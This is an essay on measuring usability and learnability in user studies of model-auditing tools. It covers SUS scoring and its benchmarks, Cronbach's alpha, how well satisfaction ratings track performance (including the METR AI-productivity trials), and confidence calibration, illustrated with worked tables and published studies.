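Fred Davis published his two scales in 1989 as part of the technology acceptance model, a theory that people take up software largely because they believe it is useful and easy to use. Perceived usefulness is the belief that a system would improve one's job performance, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take little effort. Tool studies benefit from scoring the two separately, because a combined score would hide any difference between them. When Quériaux and colleagues asked nine people about both for their bank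 dashboard, usefulness averaged 4.36 out of 5, but the item about little learning effort averaged only 3.78.

For the NASA-TLX, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare these six in pairs and choose which of each pair contributed more to their workload, and the researcher uses these choices to weight the ratings. Many studies skip the comparisons, and some shorten the questionnaire further. *Notrix* kept four of the six questions, including one about how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, or annoyed" participants felt. This question combines five feelings, and an auditor may well be irritated by slow software without feeling insecure, so even standard questionnaires have some of the faults above.

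The Single Ease Question is "Overall, how difficult or easy was this task?", answered on a seven-point scale from very difficult to very easy. It takes a few seconds to answer. *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability* describes it as the usual measure for a single task, and the SUS as the usual measure for a whole session. AdaVision's participants answered a similar question after each round, about how difficult it was to find bugs.

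If participants rate each task right after finishing it, while they still remember it, the ratings show which tasks caused trouble. A single rating at the end gives their overall opinion, but the last or worst task may count for too much. Stopping to rate every short task interrupts the work, though, and participants who have just rated three tasks as difficult may feel obliged to rate the tool as difficult too. A study with two or three long tasks can easily use both kinds of rating.

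The order of the final questionnaire also matters. Brooke's instructions, which the web developer Meiert reproduces, are to give the SUS before any discussion and to ask for immediate responses. Talking with the moderator about what went wrong could change the ratings. In the *PatchLens* study, participants completed the SUS, then took a 13-question knowledge test, and then rated how well they understood each topic. The test therefore couldn't affect their usability ratings, but it gave them a basis for judging their own understanding.

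### Scoring one SUS form

The odd-numbered SUS items are positive and the even-numbered ones are negative, so the researcher has to reverse the scores of the negative ones before adding. An odd item contributes the response minus 1, and an even item contributes 5 minus the response. Every item then contributes between 0 and 4, with 4 the most favourable. Here is an invented form from one participant, with the items shortened.

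| Item | Response | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Would use it often | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 2. Too complex | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 3 | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 3 | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| 8. Awkward to use | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
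| 9. Felt confident using it | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 4 | 5 − 4 | 1 |

The contributions add up to 26. The ten items can contribute at most 40, so the researcher multiplies the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100, which here is 65. The researcher scores a blank item as a 3.

The reversed items are meant to counter agreement bias and catch people who aren't reading. Someone who ticks the same number for every statement scores 50, whichever number it is. If all ten statements were positive, ticking only 5s would score 100.

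But reversed items also cause mistakes. If the participant above had missed that item 2 was negatively worded and ticked 4, the score would have dropped to 60. If the researcher had forgotten to reverse the even items, the score would have been 55.

Lewis reports a 2011 study in which he and Jeff Sauro tested whether alternating positive and negative statements to guard against agreement bias is worth the trouble. They compared the standard SUS with an all-positive version, using ratings of seven websites from 213 people. The average score was 52.2 on the standard version and 49.3 on the all-positive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they found no sign of agreement bias in either. But they estimated that participants had made mistakes on about 17% of the standard forms, and they found that researchers had made scoring errors in three of 27 data sets that other people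 had sent them. Lewis therefore suggests that researchers who are new to the SUS consider the all-positive version, particularly for remote studies without a moderator.

In a moderated study, the moderator can check the form before the participant leaves. Someone who strongly agrees that a tool is both easy and awkward to use has probably misread an item. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a questionnaire on how reliable a language model's answers seem, uses paired items partly as a check of this kind. It found that similar ratings on both items of a pair usually reflected uncertainty or mixed impressions, not random ticking. An apparent contradiction is therefore a reason to ask the participant about it rather than discard the form.

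### What is 68 the average of?

Researchers usually compare SUS scores with an average of 68, which Sauro calculated in 2011 from 446 studies with over 5,000 individual responses. He and Lewis later turned the same data into a grading curve, on which scores from 65.0 to 71.0 get a C and cover the 41st to 59th percentiles. A score of 80 gets an A− and is better than about 85% of the studies. SUS scores aren't percentages, so a score of 65 doesn't mean that a tool is 65% usable or that 65% of people liked it.

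Of those 446 studies, 174 tested public websites, which averaged 67.0. Business software averaged 67.6, and software for a company's internal use averaged 76.7. None of the categories Lewis lists is close to a research prototype for inspecting models. Individual products differ far more than these groups do. In another survey he cites, Google search scored 92.7 and Excel 56.5. An auditing tool has more in common with a spreadsheet than with a search box, so a score slightly below 68 isn't necessarily bad.

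The average is most useful when a study has no baseline. A baseline score is a better comparison because similar people did similar tasks with both tools. ExCritique gets a C on the grading curve and its spreadsheet baseline gets a C+, but these grades add nothing to the direct comparison. Some studies use no benchmark. *Usability, User Experience, and Acceptability of the Trail Making Test* (2026), for example, has no threshold for acceptable usability.

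Grades also make small studies look more precise than they are. FINCH scored 82, which is an A, and Kleinau and colleagues describe that score as excellent. But with five participants, changing one answer by one point moves the average by half a point. If three of the 50 answers had been one point less favourable, the score would have been 80.5, an A−.

### Does the SUS measure ease of learning?

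For a while, the SUS seemed to contain a separate measure of learnability. In 2009, Lewis and Sauro proposed that items 4 and 10, about needing technical support and having to learn a lot first, formed this smaller scale. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike. The two items formed a separate group in their own data, in their reanalysis of another team's data, and in other researchers' work with an Italian version of the SUS. The idea was attractive because anyone who had used the SUS could get a second measure from the answers they already had, and over 350 publications cited the paper.

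Later studies did not find the same grouping. Lewis and Sauro (2017), in *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale*, then analysed 9,156 completed forms from 112 studies and compared three models of how the answers were related. They measured fit with an index on which 0.90 or more counts as good. The model with one overall factor scored 0.80, and the one with separate factors for usability and learnability scored 0.84. The best model, which separated the positive items from the negative ones, scored 0.96. Items 4 and 10 are both negative, which probably helps explain why they seemed to belong together.

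Lewis and Sauro withdrew their recommendation, "with some regret", and now advise researchers to report only the overall score unless there is good evidence for a learnability scale in their field. *Perspicacious* (2026), on a platform for course designers, still takes an average of 78.8 from eight users as a sign of good ease of use and learnability. The score is good for overall usability, but it can't show specifically that the platform was easy to learn.

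Researchers can look at single items instead, though Brooke warned against this. Lewis thinks items 7 and 10 may sometimes be useful for measuring learnability, and he gives formulas for the expected score on each item at a given overall score. At the average overall score of 68, the formulas give about 3.7 for item 7 and 2.1 for item 10, for which lower is better. *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026) reports 4.55 and 1.35, both clearly better than expected at that average. However, item 7 is about how quickly "most people" would learn the system. A PhD student who rates an auditing tool on it is guessing about others, so item 10 is closer to the participant's own experience.

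### Cronbach's alpha

Before adding several items into one score, researchers usually check whether people answered them consistently. The most common measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how much scores differ between participants. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, participants' totals vary widely, so the last fraction is small and alpha is close to 1. If the items are unrelated, high and low ratings tend to cancel out in the totals, and alpha is close to 0.

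Suppose five people rate three statements about learning a tool. The last two columns show what happens if the researcher replaces the third statement with one about whether the text is large enough to read.

| Participant | Learned quickly | Took little effort | Needed little help | Total | Text large enough | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 2 | 11 |
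| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Variance | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 12.8 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

With the original three items, the item variances add up to 4.9, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 4.9/12.8) = 0.93. The replacement item got the same five ratings as the original, but from different people. The item variances therefore still add up to 4.9, but alpha falls to 3/2 × (1 − 4.9/6.8) = 0.42. The average total is 10.6 either way, so someone who looked only at averages would not notice that one item didn't belong.

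Lewis gives 0.70 to 0.95 as the usual acceptable range for alpha. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) asked 300 people about words that a model uses in surprising ways, such as "problems", which it treats as a sign of a positive product review. Alpha was 0.91 for the SUS, which is within Lewis's range, and 0.45 for the NASA-TLX, which is below it. Qu and colleagues therefore averaged the ten SUS items into one score but analysed the six NASA-TLX workload items separately.

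The low figure means that a single workload score would have been hard to interpret. It doesn't mean that the workload questions are flawed, because there is no strong reason for the six answers to correlate. A task can be mentally demanding without being rushed, and reading product reviews on a screen takes hardly any physical effort.

Alpha also depends on the number of items. If all items vary about equally and the average correlation between them is r, then

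α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Quériaux and colleagues got an alpha of 0.62 for their four ease-of-use items and reported each item separately. That alpha implies an average correlation between items of about 0.29, and ten items with the same average correlation would have reached 0.80. In Qu and colleagues' study, the implied average correlations are about 0.50 for the SUS and 0.12 for the NASA-TLX, so the difference between their alphas isn't due only to the number of items. An alpha from nine people, as in the bank study, could easily have been quite different with another nine.

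A high alpha doesn't prove that a questionnaire measures what its authors intended. Four rewordings of "the tool was easy to learn" would probably have a very high alpha but leave out most of what makes a tool easy to learn. If everyone took "the tool" to include machine learning itself, they would misread all four items in the same way. A high alpha also doesn't prove that the items measure only one thing. The SUS had an alpha of 0.91 across Lewis and Sauro's 9,156 forms, even though the answers fell into two groups.

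### Why researchers write their own items

Standard items are general by design, but researchers often want to know something specific. Wang and colleagues had 13 graduate students use ATMSeer to choose a model for predicting credit risk, then rate four statements from 1 to 5: that the tool was easy to learn, that it was easy to use, that they were confident in the model they had selected, and that they would use the tool in future. Eleven agreed that they were confident in their model, and 12 agreed that they would use the tool.

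The item about the selected model was the most useful of the four. The SUS has an item about confidence in using the system, but someone can be comfortable with a tool and still doubt what it produced. The two participants who disagreed wanted to check their model with tools they already knew, which is useful for a developer to know. The other three items are close to ones in the SUS. Using them in place of the full SUS made the form shorter, but Wang and colleagues lost the chance to compare their tool with others.

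That loss is easy to underestimate because items from different studies look similar. *Notrix*'s participants rated how easy the interface's features were to learn, on a seven-point scale. Dilawer and Humayoun's participants rated how easy the tool and its charts were to learn, together in one item, on a five-point scale. Quériaux and colleagues' participants rated how little effort learning took. These three results can't show which tool was easiest to learn.

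Researchers also rarely test the items they write. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) cites a review of 68 studies of speech interfaces, in which 38 of the 40 papers that used questionnaires used custom-built ones, often with a single item per construct. That review, *The State of Speech in HCI* (2018), found that a number of these measures had not been tested for reliability or validity.

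Testing a questionnaire properly takes a separate project. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which presents a new scale for how predictable a system seems to its users, lists the steps as careful item writing, expert review, feedback from the target population and statistical validation. According to Lewis, factor analysis alone takes at least five participants per item, so a ten-item scale needs at least 50 people, which is more than most studies of auditing tools have.

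Brooke's original paper on the SUS also reported no test of reliability, validity or factor structure, according to the HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots. Evidence of its reliability and validity came later, because thousands of people answered the same ten items. A questionnaire written for one tool and never used again can't accumulate evidence this way.

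Adapting a standard questionnaire can give up the same advantages. In a comment on Meiert's *Revitalizing SUS, the System Usability Scale*, Brooke wrote that rewriting the SUS to make it more "relevant" effectively invalidates it. Small changes seem safe. Lewis recommends replacing "cumbersome" in item 8 with "awkward", because some non-native speakers didn't understand "cumbersome". He and Sauro also found that leaving out any one item moved the average score by less than a point, provided that researchers multiply by 100/36 instead of 2.5. Researchers can therefore leave out item 1, about using the system frequently, which makes little sense for a tool that someone needs once before each release. Without item 1, the form scored above would come to 63.9 instead of 65.

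A better compromise is to use a standard questionnaire unchanged and add a few items about the tool's purpose. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) did this for a dashboard that presents the results of safety tests on chatbots. Its nine added items covered, for example, whether the dashboard revealed new insights and whether professionals could trust its data for decisions. Participants also completed two general usability questionnaires, the SUS and the 16-item Post-Study System Usability Questionnaire, for a total of 35 items. One would probably have been enough, since the two measure much the same thing and tired participants answer carelessly.

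Researchers who add their own items should print the exact wording and report each item's score separately, unless they have good evidence that the items measure the same thing. Readers can then at least see whether "validate" could have meant two different things to participants.

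## Do people who rate a tool easy to learn use it well?

A participant who agrees with "I learned to use this tool quickly" is describing how learning felt, and may be sincerely mistaken. Most participants can't compare their progress with anyone else's, and someone who has misunderstood a tool may not know it. To find out how easy a tool is to learn, researchers can instead measure how people's work changes with practice.

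### Measuring learning directly

The simplest measure of learning is time to first success, such as the minutes until a participant finds a failure that a second person confirms. The result depends on when timing starts. AdaVision's participants practised for ten minutes before their first test round, so timing from that round would miss much of their learning. When failures are common, a participant may also find one by luck before understanding the tool.

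Researchers can also count errors over several tasks of similar difficulty. Here are invented averages for two tools:

| Tool | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Tool B is easier to start with, but people eventually stop making errors with tool A. Someone who filled in a questionnaire after the first task would probably rate B as easier to learn, and a study with only one short task would give the same result. Researchers have to vary the order of the tasks between participants, or the drop in errors with A might only mean that the last task was easy.

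A third measure is retention, or how well people can still use the tool after a break. Participants come back a week or a month later and do a similar task without a tutorial. Retention matters a lot for a tool that a team opens once before each release, since its users may have to relearn it every time.

Few studies measure how long people take to learn a tool or how well they remember how to use it. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, mention a well-known list of five usability measures that includes both. But when they sorted the measures in 73 studies, neither had its own category among the performance measures, and learnability appeared only among the attitudes that participants reported. The average study lasted just over half an hour, so participants had little time to forget what they had learned.

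There is much more evidence on a related question, which is whether people who are satisfied with software also perform well with it.

### How closely do satisfaction and performance agree?

Nielsen and Levy (1994), in *Measuring usability*, distinguished how much users like a system from how well they can use it. In the 57 published studies they reviewed, people preferred the system they performed best with in about three quarters of cases. Sauro gives the correlation between performance and preference in that work as 0.44. Frøkjær and colleagues (2000), as summarised by Hornbæk and Law, found no correlation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in data from one experiment, and recommended measuring all three.

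Published papers rarely give enough detail to calculate how users' satisfaction correlates with their performance, so Hornbæk and Law requested the raw data from 386 studies and got usable data from 73. Satisfaction correlated at 0.164 with effectiveness (39 studies) and 0.196 with efficiency (45 studies).

One way to get a feel for these numbers is to pick two participants at random and ask how often the more satisfied one also did better. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the chance is

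chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π,

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For 0.164 this gives 55%, barely better than tossing a coin. The relationship is weak but fairly consistent, since 86% of the studies that measured both had a positive correlation between effectiveness and satisfaction. Where people chose between interfaces, error rates were about 13% on the ones they preferred and 18% on the others.

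In five of the studies, participants rated their performance directly, by saying how quickly they had worked or how satisfied they were with their speed. The average correlation between these ratings and their actual times was 0.30, but it varied so much between studies that Hornbæk and Law couldn't distinguish the average from zero.

Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, got higher figures from 90 usability tests with 2,286 users, mostly of commercial products such as printers and accounting software. Satisfaction correlated with task completion at 0.51 when people rated each task just after attempting it, and at 0.24 when they rated the product once, at the end. By the formula above, the more satisfied of two people would do better 67% of the time in the first case and 58% in the second.

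That comparison probably makes ratings given after each task look better than they are. The 0.51 is an average over seven ways of calculating it, only one of which works for a rating that people give once. The table uses only that method, which averages each person's results over all their tasks. Its last two columns cover 325 people who gave both kinds of rating.

| Satisfaction compared with | After each task, all tests | At the end, all tests | After each task, same 325 people | At the end, same 325 people |
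|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Time taken | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| Errors | −0.45 | −0.16 | −0.34 | −0.23 |

Among those 325 people, ratings after each task were still a slightly better guide to completion and errors, but there was essentially no difference for time. Some of the gap in the first two columns may therefore come from differences between the tests.

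There are still good reasons to expect a rating given at the end to be less accurate. Sauro and Lewis suggest that it also reflects people's past experience with the product and their opinion of the brand. Raghavan and Perlman (2000) report in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective* that the gap between preference and performance can depend on whether people rate a product during use or afterwards.

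A more useful result for tool designers is that, in the same data, ease ratings seem to identify difficult tasks better than they identify struggling users. The correlation between satisfaction and completion rises to 0.68 when one averages over people and compares tasks, but is 0.42 when one averages over tasks and compares people. One likely reason is that people use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 and a stricter person's 3 may describe the same experience. Those differences mostly cancel out when the same people rate every task.

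### Why auditing is a hard case

Sauro and Lewis's users did tasks like filing an expense report or putting paper in a printer, and they usually knew whether they had succeeded. An auditor who has found three failures has no way of knowing how many others they missed.

Hornbæk and Law separate errors along the way, such as clicking the wrong menu, from errors in the final result. The first kind had a correlation of 0.441 with efficiency and the second only 0.155. This makes sense because a wrong answer, unlike a wrong click, may not add any time to the task. Sauro and Lewis add that people often don't notice errors in the final result, and an error that nobody notices can't lower a satisfaction rating. In a model audit, overlooking a failure or reporting one that isn't real is an error in the final result, so the correlation between ratings and performance is probably closer to the lower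 figures than to 0.51.

*The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures* (Kissel, 1995) found only a weak relation between subjective and objective measures, and its strength depended on how experienced people were with computers. In a mixed group of novices and experts, ratings may therefore reflect performance fairly well for some people and very little for others.

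### Ratings and results at a bank

In their study of the bank dashboard VERA, Quériaux and colleagues collected both ease ratings and answers they could mark as right or wrong. The dashboard shows how a language model did on tests related to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Ten people at the bank, nine of them AI researchers, answered six questions about a completed evaluation using its raw files, then six matching questions using the dashboard. The raw files totaled only 119 lines, and participants could search them.

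The ten participants got 27 of 60 answers right with the raw files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. Seven people did better with the dashboard, three did equally well with both, and nobody did worse (p = 0.016, the smallest possible value with seven people improving). The median time per question fell from 56 seconds to 30 with the dashboard, but three people were slower with it and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

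| Question | Correct with raw files | Correct with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a requirement by weakness | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Read a requirement's score and its margin of error | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Say which benchmarks a score came from | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Count the benchmarks that were run | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Count the requirements in each verdict band | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Find one of the model's actual answers | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

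Most of the gain comes from two questions, about ranking requirements and counting verdicts, where the dashboard does the sorting that people had to do themselves with the raw files. People did worse with the dashboard when counting benchmarks. The log lists benchmarks line by line, but the dashboard groups them under requirements.

The design makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the dashboard. Everyone used the raw files first, so they had already practised on the same kinds of question before using the dashboard. Quériaux and colleagues wrote two sets of questions and meant to alternate them, but after some people dropped out, eight of the ten had answered the same set with the raw files. If that set was harder, the comparison favoured the dashboard. Each question in the dashboard round also came with a link to the view that held the answer. None of this easily explains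 why participants did worse at counting benchmarks with the dashboard, so that result probably reflects a real weakness in it.

The nine people who filled in the questionnaire rated the tool's usefulness 4.36 out of 5. This high rating is consistent with the better scores, although nobody had told participants which of their answers were right.

The ratings of ease matched performance less closely. After the questions, nine people tried to start a new evaluation alone, using a four-step form. Five succeeded at the first attempt, taking between 22 seconds and three minutes. Two gave up within seconds, one ran out of time after five minutes, and one submitted the address of the wrong page. Yet the item about launching a run alone averaged 4.11. Quériaux and colleagues conclude that participants rated this more favourably than their success would suggest.

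That conclusion is probably right, but the averages don't quite prove it. Nine ratings with an average of 4.11 add up to 37. If the nine people who tried the form were also the nine who answered the questionnaire, the five who succeeded could have given 5 and the four who failed could have given a neutral 3, which makes exactly 37. With any other set of ratings that adds up to 37, at least one person who failed must have agreed that launching was easy. Publishing each person's rating next to their result would show whether anyone did.

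The two lowest-rated ease items were little learning effort, at 3.78, and finding information, at 3.89. The second rating pointed to a real problem, since people's errors with the dashboard were mostly failures to find a value, not failures to understand it. But with nine people, the gap between 3.89 and 4.11 is only two rating points, so one person could have closed it by changing a 3 to a 5. Participants also did worst at launching a run, which they rated above both of those items.

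### When a tool does more of the work

Ease ratings can also mislead when one tool is easier because its users do less. *Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness Assessment Systems* (Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski, 2021) compared three tools for finding unfairness in data and models. IBM's AI Fairness 360 checks the data automatically and reports the results. In Silva, users explore the data themselves, using a graph of how attributes such as age and sex influence one another. Google's What-If Tool falls between the two. Twelve undergraduates each used two of the three tools while thinking aloud, then named the attributes they believed were sources of bias.

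Students formed an average of 5.4 hypotheses with Silva, 3.9 with What-If and 2 with AI Fairness 360. On a census data set with 14 attributes, they covered an average of 12.0 with Silva and 8.2 with What-If. A smaller share of their conclusions was false with Silva, which had a false discovery rate of 0.54, compared with 0.75 for AI Fairness 360 and 0.89 for What-If.

Gu and colleagues report that, rather than Silva, students tended to prefer the tools that gave recommendations. One student liked that AI Fairness 360 "wasn't trial-and-error". A student who gets an answer in a few steps has little reason to consider the attributes they haven't looked at.

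The study can illustrate the problem well, but it is weak evidence for how common the problem is. Only eight students used Silva. Three of them found it confusing and preferred the other tool, and Gu and colleagues report that the six who rated its graph highly also preferred the other tool. But only three of all 12 students were satisfied with the automatic recommendations. The average and spread for hypotheses with Silva are identical to the paper's figures for the number of groups that people created in an earlier study, so it isn't clear that they describe these students. The paper also defines its false discovery rate in words as the share of attributes labelled correctly, which would reverse the result, though the rest of the discussion makes sense only if a lower rate is better.

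Students who read Silva's graph correctly gave more accurate answers and rated Silva higher than those who misread it, two of whom did poorly and said they were frustrated. Ratings and performance went together among users of the same tool, but not when students compared tools that required different amounts of effort. A study could therefore find a clear correlation between satisfaction and performance within each tool and still find that people prefer the tool they perform worse with.

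### Feeling faster

The best-known example of people misjudging how much a tool helps them comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.

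Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers recorded how long they spent on each task, and although their combined records showed a slowdown, they believed they had been faster. This doesn't necessarily mean they were bad at noticing how long a task took. At the end, they had to estimate how long it would have taken in the other condition, and no developer did the same task twice. Participants in a tool study have the same difficulty when they rate whether a tool saved them time.

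The slowdown found in the first trial is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and coding agents have improved greatly since then. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but the uncertainty range for each group included a slowdown of up to 9%.

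METR (2026) explained in February why it considered these figures unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Task times were also hard to measure because people often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, because the missing people and tasks were likely to be the ones that AI helped most.

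A March reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This is slight evidence that developers could partly predict where AI would help, even if the size of the effect was hard to judge.

The most recent estimate, from July, is much higher. Anthropic had stated that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Becker and colleagues had avoided measures based on the amount of code because AI can make code longer without getting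 more done.

Developers who say AI speeds them up are therefore quite likely to be right now that it does. We don't know whether they have become better at judging by how much, because the follow-up has no reliable measured effect to compare their estimates with.

METR's recruitment problem could also affect studies of auditing tools. Once people depend on a tool, the ones who benefit most may refuse to do the baseline round, or leave during it. All four people who dropped out of the VERA study left during the raw-file round, before using the dashboard for any questions. Quériaux and colleagues note that the people who stayed may have been more willing or able to work with raw files.

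### When ease ratings are informative

An ease rating is most informative when people give it right after a specific task and can tell whether they succeeded. For example, participants who are asked "How difficult or easy was it to filter the examples by error type?" just after filtering have seen whether the right examples appeared. "How easy was it to find the model's failures?" is harder to answer accurately because participants can't see the failures they missed.

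Comparing ease ratings across tasks within one tool is safer than comparing them across people or tools. If everyone finds the search easy and the charts hard, the charts probably have a problem. When two tools differ in how much they do for the user, a higher ease rating may only mean that people stopped looking sooner. Researchers need to check what each group found before treating the rating as an advantage.

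Low ratings are probably more useful than high ones. Someone who rates a feature as difficult has usually run into a problem, and the moderator can ask what it was, even if it was an unfamiliar machine-learning term. A rating of "easy" is harder to interpret, because the person may have learned the feature well, used only a small part of it, or made a mistake without noticing.

How easy a tool feels also matters because people can abandon a tool that they would have learned to use well. In review meetings at the bank, Quériaux and colleagues saw reviewers lose interest when the dashboard asked them to log in, so they let people use the guided mode without an account. They didn't count how many reviewers had lost interest. How easy a tool felt may well be a better predictor of whether someone will open it a second time than how many errors they made.

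## Does a participant's confidence show that a finding is correct?

Participants are usually surer of some failures they report after an audit than of others. Researchers can record this with a confidence rating, which is a participant's own statement of how sure they are that an answer or finding is right. Confident participants seem to be right somewhat more often than unconfident ones, but the link is too weak for developers to skip checking the failures that participants felt sure about, and a tool can weaken the link further.

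### Confidence in what?

A participant who says "I'm fairly confident" at the end of a session could mean at least four things, and each needs its own questionnaire item and evidence.

| Confidence in | Sample item | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | "How likely is it that this answer is right?" | Whether the answer is right |
| One's understanding of the model | "I could explain why the model made this prediction" | How well the participant predicts the model's output on new inputs |
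| One's skill with the tool | "I felt confident using the tool" | Whether the participant can complete tasks unaided |
| The tool itself | "I trust what the tool shows me" | How often the tool's output is accurate |

A participant's confidence is directly about a finding only when it is confidence in an answer. The SUS item about confidence measures how confident people felt using the system, so a high rating on it is no evidence that they found real failures.

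### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated participant gives ten findings a confidence of 70% each, about seven of them should be real. To measure calibration, researchers need the participant's percentage for each finding and someone else's judgment of whether the finding is real. A rating of 6 out of 7 is harder to use because it doesn't correspond to a known success rate.

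The simplest method is to group the findings by stated confidence and calculate the share that is correct in each group. Suppose 20 participants each report five failures with a baseline tool and five with a new tool, and rate their confidence in each as 50%, 70% or 90%. A second team then checks all 200 findings.

| Stated confidence | Baseline: findings | Baseline: correct | New tool: findings | New tool: correct |
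|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| 70% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 30 | 19 (63%) |
| 90% | 20 | 18 (90%) | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| All | 100 | 66 | 100 | 66 |

Participants were right 66% of the time with either tool, but their average confidence was 66% with the old tool and 80% with the new one. Findings they rated at 90% confidence were wrong one time in ten with the old tool and three times in ten with the new one. On a questionnaire, the rise in confidence would look like an improvement.

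The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, expresses this as a single number:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct finding and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A finding with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the score much more than confident correct findings. The score here is 0.202 for the baseline and 0.246 for the new tool. Participants using the new tool would have scored better, at 0.224, if they had given every finding the same 66% confidence. This comparison is useful in any study because the Brier score also depends on how often people are right. People with an easy task get good scores even if they can't tell which of their answers are wrong.

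Bins and Brier scores can hide whether confidence tracks accuracy across people or within each person. Suppose Ana is 90% confident in all her findings and is right about nine in ten, while Ben is 60% confident in all of his and is right about six in ten. Confidence tracks accuracy across these two people, so a team would have reason to trust Ana's reports more than Ben's. But the ratings can't help Ben decide which of his own findings to check, because he gave them all the same number. They could help only if he tended to be more confident in the findings he got right. Correlating each participant's average confidence with their total score measures only the tracking across people.

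Most tool studies produce too few findings to measure calibration well. The 16 participants in the *ExCritique* study flagged about 39 issues in total with the new tool. If those issues were sorted by confidence into three equal bins, each bin would hold about 13, and changing the verdict on one issue would move its bin's accuracy by about eight percentage points. Researchers could get more data by also showing participants a few dozen prepared claims about the model, some of them false, and asking how likely each is to be true.

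### Data scientists and charts they misread

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two tools that show which features drive a model's predictions. InterpretML draws a separate curve for each feature of a sufficiently simple model. SHAP divides the credit for each of a more complex model's predictions among the features.

The researchers first interviewed six practitioners about problems they often run into, then recreated those problems for 11 others at a large technology company. Each of the 11 used one tool to explore a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether someone earned over $50,000. For example, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to mimic a careless way of filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions spike at 38. Participants answered questions that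 led them to the relevant charts, and the researchers counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests as noticing the problem.

Even by that generous standard, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four people noticed the spike at 38, and one noticed that three differently named job categories all meant federal employees. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

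Most of the problems participants noticed were in two questions that needed little chart reading. Ten of the 11 recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. Participants noticed the other four problems in 11 of a possible 44 instances. The question about the 20 cases was the only one where average confidence fell below 5. Participants apparently noticed when a task was impossible, but they weren't much less confident when bad data produced a normal-looking chart.

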